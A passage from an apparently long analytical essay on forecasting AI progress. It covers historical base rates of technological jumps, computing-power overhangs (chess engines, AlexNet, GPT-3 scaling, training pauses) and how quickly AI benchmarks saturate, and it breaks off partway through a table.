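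AI Impacts' trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which implies a chance of about 0.3% over three years for any one trend. Sempere reached a similar figure using the time technologies took to jump. Among the technologies that jumped, the first jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it was older, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year. (The average excludes printing, which jumped in 1450.) If about 10% of technologies ever make a large, robust jump, the overall chance is about 0.1% a year.

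For AI, Sempere raised the estimated chance of such a jump ever happening to 30%, and the yearly rate to 2% if it does. Together these give 0.6% a year, or just under 2% over three years. Sempere chose the increase by judgement, partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump, and said more thought could change it substantially.

A forecaster who follows many measures is more likely to see at least one of them jump. If 50 independent trends each have a 0.1% chance of a large jump per year, the chance of at least one in three years is about 14%. For AI benchmarks, the chance would be lower at the same rate per trend, because they are far from independent.

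A more serious limitation is that AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, its threshold for a moderate jump. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so a single advance would have to take an AI agent from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. A two-year jump would not count, but it would still multiply the time horizon by about 11 and make most three-year forecasts badly wrong. The 2008 jump in chess was equal to four years of progress, and AI Impacts noted it only because the rest of the record was so regular.

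The pace of progress can also change without a jump large enough to count. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, then by 164 miles an hour each year. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump when it treated the whole record as one linear trend. A similar change in AI, such as the faster progress that may have followed the first reasoning models, would matter more to a three-year forecast than the rare events in the table.

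The historical base rate is therefore most useful for extreme outcomes. It justifies giving an enormous jump a small probability, perhaps a few percent or less on any one measure over three years. For less extreme outcomes, the errors of past AI forecasts over the same number of years are a better guide.

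## Does spare computing power lead to sudden jumps?

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, but they could be more common in AI if there is already a lot of computing power that better software could exploit. Forecasters use the word "overhang" for three different situations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Type | The spare computing power | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copying overhang | Machines that could run a new system as soon as it exists | Soon after the first powerful AI system, there are a great many copies of it. |
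| Algorithm overhang | Machines that a better method could have used earlier | When somebody finds the method, capability jumps above its trend without any new hardware. |
| Pause overhang | Machines and chip improvements that accumulate while a rule or agreement prevents large training runs | When the pause ends, capability rises unusually fast, back towards its old trend. |

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in the copying sense. It also describes the alternative, in which the software for powerful AI arrives while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

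The number of training tokens determines the approximate size of a copying overhang. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and running it takes about 2 × N operations per token. The compute used for training could therefore process about 3 × D tokens. For GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, that is about 900 billion, which matches Steinhardt's figure. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, D grows as the square root of training compute. A training run that uses a hundred times more compute then leaves enough to process ten times as many tokens.

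This calculation predicts that more work will get done, but not that the work will be better. The machines are spare only if their owner has no better use for them, such as training the next model. The algorithm and pause versions make the stronger claim that capability itself will rise above its trend.

### Stockfish at the speed of a 1990s computer

Chess provides the clearest measurements of an algorithm overhang. In 2020 hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, estimated how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, would have played on much older machines. On a 1997 home computer with a 300 MHz Pentium II, its rating would have been about 3,000. Kasparov's rating was about 2,860 when he lost that year to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. The first version of the experiment suggested that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov even on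 a 486 processor from 1994.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a follow-up by hippke, explains the method in detail and revises the date. A slower computer examines fewer positions in the same time, so hippke imitated older computers by giving the program less time. Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much time, then that copy played one with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings. The table shows some of the resulting ratings.

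| Positions examined per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The first four halvings lowered the rating by only 97 points, but the last four lowered it by 899. Kasparov's level corresponds to roughly 86,000 positions per move, about 1/200 of the number in the top row.

To match these speeds to calendar years, hippke replaced general speed ratings with published measurements of Stockfish 8 on old processors. This moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Real home-computer programs reached that level in about 2006, so the gap shrank from around 15 years to around 10. In computing power, hippke puts the gap at two to three orders of magnitude.

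The estimate has errors in both directions. Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so Stockfish 8 may lose less on a slow machine than the table suggests. But the simulated old computers had more memory than most real ones.

A computer from 1997 could have run Stockfish 8, but programmers then might not have had enough computing power to develop it. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of modern computing power.

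### The same test in the other direction

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed a more complete experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to know how easily software improves, because this affects how fast AI would progress if much more research effort went into it. Chess programs have improved because the software is better, because computers are faster, and because programmers have adapted the software to faster computers. The first and third causes are hard to separate.

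Christiano therefore suggested two matches. In the first, the programs play on old hardware, and researchers find the least compute the new program needs to beat the old one. This measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. In the second, the programs play on modern hardware, and researchers find how much extra compute the old program needs to keep up. This measures the same improvement plus the benefit of adapting to faster machines.

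Christiano imagined a new program that could win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The same software progress would then look like a factor of 100 by the first comparison and 10,000 by the second, but only the first describes an overhang on the old machines.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports hippke's attempt at the second match. Rebel 6, an old version of a program that had won the world computer championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. This showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much, since an even larger gap in strength would have produced the same score.

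Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home computers became about eight times faster over those years, and giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 points. That was half of the gap between the two versions on a public rating list, but 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other. By these figures, hardware accounts for 30–50% of the progress and software for the rest, although hippke tested only very fast games.

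Christiano later described a comparison between Stockfish 8 and Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion. Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used, while progress in hardware had cut the cost of winning it by far more than a thousandfold. Hardware progress therefore mattered more than software progress for playing at the level of 1995, but software mattered more for playing at the level of 2015, because Fritz could hardly reach that level with any realistic amount of compute.

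### Why a large gap doesn't imply a jump

Stockfish 8 came 19 years after Deep Blue's victory. If software improved steadily over that time, a gap of two to three orders of magnitude means the compute needed for a given standard of play halved every two to three years. Such a gap can build up without a jump in any single year.

The ratings suggest that this is roughly what happened. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and that progress had been smooth from year to year since the 1960s, except in the last five years of the data. Throughout those decades, existing computers could have run a better program than anyone had written. Programmers used up this potential gradually, as they found improvements. A jump would have required somebody to find many years' worth of improvements at once.

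Hippke's ratings also show how much the size of such a jump would depend on the starting point. A program that suddenly became able to use 64 times more compute would gain 1,127 points if it started from 4,300 positions per move, but only 272 points if it started from 273,000. At Grace's rate, those gains equal about 23 years and about five years of progress. Converting an overhang from orders of magnitude into years of progress therefore requires knowing how performance responds to compute.

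Other fields show similar diminishing returns. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and finds that linear gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power. One would therefore expect chess ratings to rise steadily if computers kept getting exponentially faster.

The Swedish rating list described earlier is a small test of what happens when hardware suddenly becomes available. In 2008, the list moved some programs to a computer that, according to AI Impacts, had twice the clock speed and eight times the memory of the old one. Better hardware had existed for some time, but the list had not used it. The switch produced a modest jump of about 120 points, equal to a little over two years of progress at Grace's rate.

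Steady progress was also common in the fields Grace studied besides chess and Go, which included factoring large numbers, simulating physical systems, solving logic and scheduling problems, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were about 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, and mostly came in small steps. But performance on individual problems could improve abruptly. In competitions for programs that solve logic problems, average performance rose by 5–15% a year, while gains on particular problems varied widely.

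Grace warns that people tend to study algorithms with unusually fast progress. Chess may have the opposite bias. A commenter on Christiano's proposal points out that a field with a long, consistent record has probably not had a huge breakthrough, and that a single paper can sometimes make a previously impossible calculation easy. The chess record shows that an overhang can exist for decades without causing a large jump, but it doesn't rule out such a jump in other fields.

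Chess programs like Stockfish 8 also differ from modern AI in that humans wrote most of their rules. Neural networks must first be trained, which takes a lot of computing power. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, can play at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering just one continuation per move. Older Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. An old computer might have been able to run a trained network like KataGo's, but not to train it. Forecasters therefore have to consider separately whether there was enough hardware to train a neural network and whether there was enough to run it.

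### AlexNet and the graphics processors

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, is a more promising example of an overhang in machine learning. In 2012 it won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs and get five guesses for each. The winning error rates had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut the error to 16.4%, and a version trained on additional images reached 15.3%.

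The size of AlexNet's jump depends on how progress is measured. The image recognition error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet, which then reduced it by another 9.4. At the earlier rate, that reduction would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same figure, but also gives four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate and six if it is measured by one divided by the error rate. All three estimates rest on only two earlier contests, so the trend could have been almost any shape.

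*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics processors, or GPUs. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips can also do the many parallel calculations that a neural network needs. The Toronto team used ordinary GTX 580 cards that anyone with a modest budget could have bought.

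But researchers had already been using GPUs for neural networks since 2004, according to *CUDA Perceptron in 2008* (Tramel, 2025). In 2006 a Microsoft team used a GPU to train networks for reading documents, but training was only about three times faster than on an ordinary processor.

By 2009 the gains were much larger. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported speed-ups of up to 70 times over a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported that GPUs made training about a hundred times faster for networks of the same general type as AlexNet. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Ciresan,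 Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three smaller image benchmarks, using networks trained on GPUs.

Data and memory had also held back progress. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled images and note that datasets of that size had only recently become available. The GPU that Raina and colleagues used had 1 gigabyte of memory, while AlexNet's two GPUs had 6 gigabytes in total. AlexNet also relied on better training methods, one of which let a network reach the same error six times faster in a smaller test.

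GPU memory and speed still limited AlexNet's size. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results from faster GPUs and larger datasets alone, which suggests that the project was short of computing power rather than having a large surplus. There was probably a small algorithm overhang on ImageNet, since a few years of GPU research had not yet affected the contest's results. But a jump of three to six years' progress, measured against a very short trend, is weak evidence that hidden computing power causes large jumps.

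### GPT-3 and the hundredfold projects

Forecasters identified AlexNet as a possible overhang after the event. Predictions published beforehand are rarer, but GPT-3 prompted one. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones (2020) argued that companies could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. GPT-3 had shown that scaling worked, so Jones expected it to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

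Jones's argument was mainly about money. The computing power for GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings. Jones thought it entirely plausible that one of them would spend a billion dollars or more on a model 100 times larger. Cheaper chips might cut the cost by a factor of ten or more.

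The post also listed possible obstacles, including the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of processors and the limited supply of chips. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had required about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A project a hundred times larger would therefore have needed about as many chips as Nvidia sold to all data centres in a quarter. Several companies were supposed to start such projects at once, and although they had the money, most of the hardware they needed did not yet exist.

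Nine months later, no published project had come close to using 100 times GPT-3's compute. In a comment, Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and said that persuading people with large budgets to pay for such projects had been much harder than expected. Jones still thought there was a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but that a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

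The training compute of publicly known models grew more slowly. Google's PaLM appeared in April 2022, 21 months after Jones's post, with about eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, it was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is over 30 times GPT-3's compute.

This is roughly in line with the old trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, a rate that produces a hundredfold increase in a little over three years. Growth at that rate from GPT-3's publication would bring compute to about 17 times GPT-3's by the time of PaLM and 66 times by the time of GPT-4. There is no sign of a sudden release of spare capacity. Some acceleration remains possible, because Epoch AI's 90% range for yearly growth between February 2022 and May 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

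A reply to Jones's post had suggested why other companies might not move quickly. Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, did not share OpenAI's belief that scaling up simple methods was enough. Companies were also still using the flawed 2020 recipe for dividing compute between model size and data, so a project a hundred times larger would probably have wasted much of its budget.

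### The search for catch-up growth after pauses

The pause version of the argument has no direct precedent in AI, so Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for one in other technologies. The group's 2023 article *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the search, which covered several hundred graphs from the discontinuity project and from a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of different technologies.

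Heninger looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the catch-up had to come from inputs that kept improving during the pause. None of the graphs showed the full pattern.

Land speed records came closest. They stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. During the pause, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Jet-powered cars then raised the record very quickly for two years, but it never quite returned to its pre-war trend, and another pause followed. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on land speed records, and that somebody might have built a jet-powered car sooner if the record had mattered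 more.

The capacity of optical cables matches the predicted graph better, since it paused and then caught up completely. However, the cause was internal to the technology. One generation of cable required three technical changes at once instead of one, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators likewise slowed when existing designs reached their limits and sped up when physicists invented new ones.

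Legal bans provided even less support. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less afterward than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

The search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence against a pause overhang than its size suggests. Most of the graphs cannot be used to test the idea because nothing outside the technology had interrupted progress, and Heninger does not say how many can. Still, the result shows that catch-up growth is not a well-documented pattern that forecasters can safely assume.

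Readers of the article proposed US naval tonnage between the world wars as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleship construction, while aircraft and engines kept improving. After the treaty system collapsed and the war began, the United States built enough ships to raise its navy's total tonnage from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, according to the dataset under discussion. The reader who made the case argued that the new aircraft carriers could immediately use 20 years of improvements in aviation.

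Heninger found a pattern resembling overhang in the figures for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. After a naval historian criticized the work, Heninger concluded that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some values seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The historian also argued that the US carrier fleet grew because the country was at war, and that it would have had at most 30 large carriers in 1945 if there had been neither the treaties nor the war.

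Even with perfect data, total tonnage would mostly reflect how much a country spends on its navy, so it can't distinguish the effect of releasing a technological backlog from the effect of a wartime budget. A better measure would be the performance of ships or aircraft for a given cost.

### Would a pause in AI lead to a jump?

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute causes rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must be able to catch up to roughly where they would have been without the limit.

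Governments could avoid the first condition by raising the limit gradually. Heninger expects that many temporary bans would become permanent or give way to stricter rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on detailed guidelines the following year, and research resumed under new restrictions.

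The second condition depends on what continues to grow during the pause. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation. Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that spending on training has grown 2.4-fold. Dividing one by the other leaves about 1.8-fold a year for better hardware and other factors, such as longer training runs. After a three-year pause, the possible increase in the largest training run would be:

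- about 85-fold if companies immediately spent as much as they would have without the pause (4.4³)
- about sixfold if they spent only as much as before the pause, but on better hardware (1.8³)
- none if both spending and hardware had stood still.

In all three outcomes, developers get no further than they would have without a pause. The concern is that several years of progress might happen within months, leaving researchers and governments less time to adapt to each new level of capability.

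Critics of the overhang argument think a pause would slow nearly everything AI progress needs. AI companies are major customers for advanced chips, so chip makers would sell less, build fewer factories and invest less in new designs. Investors would move their money elsewhere, and fewer students would choose a career in AI. Heninger makes the same point in explaining how AI differs from land speed records. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines kept improving without them.

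Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress makes further progress easier. Better models bring in revenue, attract talent and investment, produce useful data and help with research. Developers also learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations would probably go better if the same company had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. A company that skipped the smaller run after a pause would have to learn the lessons of both runs at once.

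Defenders of the overhang argument reply that chips would keep improving even during a pause. Nvidia also sells processors for video games, and companies would still need chips to run the models they already had. The most likely kind of pause would restrict only the largest training runs, so researchers could continue to improve algorithms on smaller models, and companies could keep earning money from existing products.

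One defender estimated that during a three-year pause hardware would become 64 times more cost-effective, algorithms would improve by the same factor, and companies would become willing to spend eight times more, for a combined increase of about 32,000-fold. This is far too large for a forecast, because the defender assumed that spending and algorithms would advance as if there were no pause, and that hardware would improve fourfold a year, more than twice the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures.

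People therefore disagree mostly because they have different kinds of pause in mind. A limit on the largest training runs would leave most of the inputs growing, and a forecaster should expect at least some catch-up if the limit ended abruptly. A halt to all AI research would weaken many of those inputs. A halt to the production of advanced chips would stop hardware from accumulating, although algorithms could still improve.

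A short pause at a single company could not show whether spare computing power leads to sudden jumps. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, it rises by only about 6% in two weeks. A catch-up of that size would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between models on any benchmark.

The company's competitors would also carry on, chip makers would have no reason to change their plans, and employees and investors could expect work to resume soon. Even a surge of results in the following weeks would be hard to interpret without a forecast of what the company would have achieved if it had not stopped. A useful test would need a pause long enough to create a measurable backlog, and a forecast of the trend published before the pause began.

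### The verdict on overhang

The copying version is well supported as a claim about capacity, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy. The prediction that this capacity will make powerful AI arrive suddenly is *not fairly tested*.

The chess experiments show an algorithm overhang, in that existing machines could have run much better software years earlier. But this gap did not produce a large jump in chess, and Jones's prediction of projects a hundred times larger within months also failed. AlexNet is at most a small success for the rule that overhangs lead to large jumps. These few cases justify assigning a low probability to a jump from this cause, but they don't rule one out.

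Pause overhang is *not fairly tested*. Heninger's search found no historical pattern that forecasters can rely on, and the arguments on both sides depend on how chip makers, investors and researchers would react to a pause that has never happened.

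## How long does it take to saturate a benchmark?

The rule of predictable saturation is hard to test because researchers use "saturated" in at least four ways. A benchmark may count as saturated when AI matches humans on it, when the best score passes a fixed level, when models reach the highest score its faulty questions allow, or when it no longer separates the leading models. A benchmark can meet one of these definitions years before it meets another.

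### Four definitions and the dates they give

A human baseline depends on which humans took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH, a set of competition problems, in March 2021. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Google's Minerva passed the student's score after 15 months, and OpenAI's o1, tested on a sample of 500 problems, passed the medallist's after 42.

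*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats a benchmark as saturated once the best models score above 90%, which avoids having to choose which humans to compare them with. This threshold can give a much later date than a human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions published in November 2023, o1 beat experts with PhDs, who scored about 70%, after 10 months. No model passed 90% until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 24 months after publication.

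Faulty questions can prevent a model from scoring 100% on a benchmark. Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. If correct answers to all of those questions are marked wrong, a model that always answers correctly would score about 93.5%. A curve that Krakauer fitted to MMLU records levels off at 94%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. It calls a benchmark stagnated if those scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum, because a new kind of model may spread them out again.

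Whether a benchmark looks saturated can also depend on the software that connects the model to the test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system.

### Records on older benchmarks

The broadest historical survey covers the years before ChatGPT. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results up to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language processing. They studied how records rose on those with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 record histories from 654 benchmarks. An algorithm sorted these by shape:

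- 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

The late bursts make saturation hard to predict from early scores, since a forecaster who extended the flat stretch would have expected little further progress. Ott and colleagues conclude that gains on particular tasks usually follow no clear pattern.

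Records can level off because models reach the benchmark's ceiling, methods stop improving, or researchers lose interest. These causes are hard to tell apart in the survey, which compares each record with the best result reported for the same benchmark. Scores on a test that researchers abandoned at 60% can follow the same curve as scores on one where models reached 99%, so the 35% is not the share of benchmarks that were saturated.

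The data also have large gaps. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too little history to measure. Ott and colleagues estimated from a small sample that their database contained about a third of all published record results.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They chose mostly tests that appeared in at least five of 61 reports by major AI developers, then added some to cover neglected types, such as multilingual tests. For each one, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

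SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = e^(−R²)

n is the number of questions, SE is an estimate of how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance, and R is the actual gap divided by SE. The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, which requires a gap smaller than about 0.6 SE.

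On MATH-500, the 500-problem sample of MATH, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That number depends heavily on the formula's use of √n, where the usual formula for sampling error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had only 22. With n in the formula, SE for MATH-500 falls to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which counts as low saturation.

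Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters across the whole set of benchmarks. The ranking from least to most saturated changed little, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to a benchmark's ceiling, although Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires models to be near it. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99, but its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as a sign of stagnation, so the 29 benchmarks include at least one on which models may still improve a great deal.

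They then looked for properties that might explain the differences:

- **Age.** High saturation was more common among benchmarks over 60 months old (54.5%) than among those from the past 24 months (42.9%). The trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent factors in an analysis that considered several properties together.
- **Size.** The other was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula. If MATH-500 had a hundred times as many questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.42.
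- **Expert curation.** Tests that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. But the groups differed significantly in age overall, so it is hard to know how much the experts contributed.
- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones. But only four of the 60 had hidden questions. If private and public tests saturate at the same rate, there is a 7% chance that none of the four would be saturated, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

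Forecasters should therefore not assume that a private test will last longer, but the study is too small to show that secrecy makes no difference.

### Lifetimes from ImageNet to the Remote Labor Index

The table gives approximate lifetimes for some of the best-known benchmarks. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SuperGLUE is its harder replacement.

| Benchmark | Introduced | Time to pass a human baseline | Time to reach 90% |
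|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | About 5 years | About 4 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 14 months | 20 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 20 months | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 39 months | 39 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | 15 or 42 months | 42 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 10 months | 24 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | No comparable baseline | 14 months, on revised questions |
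| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Not reached | Unfinished, 41.3% after 13 months |

Some entries would change under stricter conditions. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% on MMLU in December 2023 by generating 32 answers to each question, but it scored 83.7% with the usual method.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are at research level. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

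OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which could have inflated its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had not seen, compared with 25% of the 28 it had access to, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Errors in the questions turned out to be a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score only about 67%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

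In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The 38% and 97.6% scores come from different sets of questions, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from better models and how much from corrected problems.

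Although FrontierMath Tier 4 could no longer measure the best model's progress, it could still separate some leading models. OpenAI's table of scores, reproduced by the AI software company Vellum, gives 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Using the first and fourth of these scores in Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives an index of about 0.18, which counts as low saturation.

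*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests a different kind of ability by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in the 2025 paper met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

### Have benchmark lifetimes shortened?

The time to reach 90% does not shorten steadily across the whole table. It fell from about four years for ImageNet to 20 months for GLUE, doubled for MMLU and MATH, then fell to 24 months for GPQA Diamond and 14 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The trend is clearly downward among benchmarks from 2020 onwards, but there are only four finished examples.

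Leaving out unsaturated benchmarks can create such a trend by itself. Suppose that benchmarks released in any year are equally likely to take one, two, three, four or five years to saturate. By the end of 2026, every benchmark released at the end of 2021 has saturated, after an average of three years. Among those released at the end of 2024, only the ones that take one or two years have saturated, so their average is a year and a half. Saturation times appear to have halved, even though their distribution is the same.

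The remedy is to count an unfinished benchmark as having lasted at least as long as its current age, or to ask what share of each year's benchmarks saturate within a fixed time, such as two years. Akhtar and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of this kind. Of the benchmarks in their youngest group, 42.9% were already highly saturated. If those benchmarks were all exactly 24 months old, and the same share of the remaining ones became saturated every 24 months after that, at least 75% of benchmarks over 60 months old should have been saturated. The actual figure was 54.5%.

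Newer benchmarks may therefore be saturating faster than older ones did. But developers tend to stop reporting results on a test once every model does well on it, so a sample based on recent reports will leave out many old benchmarks that saturated long ago and overrepresent those that took longer.

The table's focus on famous benchmarks also skews its results. Ott and colleagues found that among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. A benchmark that few people try can remain unsolved for years even if it isn't especially difficult.

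Benchmark designers also change the difficulty on purpose. Early scores were about 43% on MMLU but about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. At a constant rate of progress, the harder tests should have taken longer to saturate.

Measuring progress in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, helps allow for different starting points. A score of 50% is odds of 1, and 90% is odds of 9. Between each benchmark's first score and its first result above 90%, the odds doubled about every 11 months on MMLU, every five months on MATH, every six months on GPQA Diamond and every month and a half on FrontierMath Tier 4. They have doubled about every three months on the Remote Labor Index. Correcting the multiple-choice tests for lucky guesses shortens the doubling time to about nine months for MMLU and under five for GPQA Diamond, but doesn't change the broad pattern.

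This is better evidence of acceleration than the lifetimes, because it accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and can include one that isn't saturated yet. But it covers five famous benchmarks on different subjects, and the questions in the fastest one changed partway through.

Designers can also make a benchmark last longer by choosing harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had resolved as of August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored 0%. If this benchmark takes years to saturate, its harder problems will raise the average benchmark lifetime even if AI progress continues at the same pace.

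### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index rose by 38.8 percentage points in 13 months, or about 3 points a month. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will reach 90% in another 16 months, around March 2028.

An S-shaped curve gives an earlier date. The logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, rises in a straight line when a score follows a logistic curve from 0% to 100%. Using natural logarithms:

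- 2.5% is log-odds of −3.66.
- 41.3% is log-odds of −0.35.
- 90% is log-odds of 2.20.

The score rose 3.31 in 13 months, or 0.255 a month. At that rate, the remaining 2.55 would take 10 months, which gives a date around September 2027. The two forecasts use the same two measurements but differ by half a year.

The gap would be much wider if the ceiling were below 100%. Judges may disagree about what counts as good work, and some projects may have unclear instructions, so perhaps no agent could satisfy the judges on every project. The table shows three logistic curves that pass exactly through 2.5% and 41.3%.

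| Assumed ceiling | Score halfway between the two measurements | Score in November 2027 |
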